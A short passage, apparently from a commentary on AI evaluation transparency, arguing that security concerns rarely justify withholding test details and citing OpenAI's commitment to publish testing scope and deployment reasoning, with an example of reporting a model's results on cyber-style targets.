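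Security is a weak reason for leaving most of this out. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing and the reasoning behind its deployment decisions, with redactions allowed for safety or to protect intellectual property. Reporting that a model failed on nine of eleven targets, with the process sandbox on and 40 hours for each, would not help an attacker, though naming an unpatched product could.
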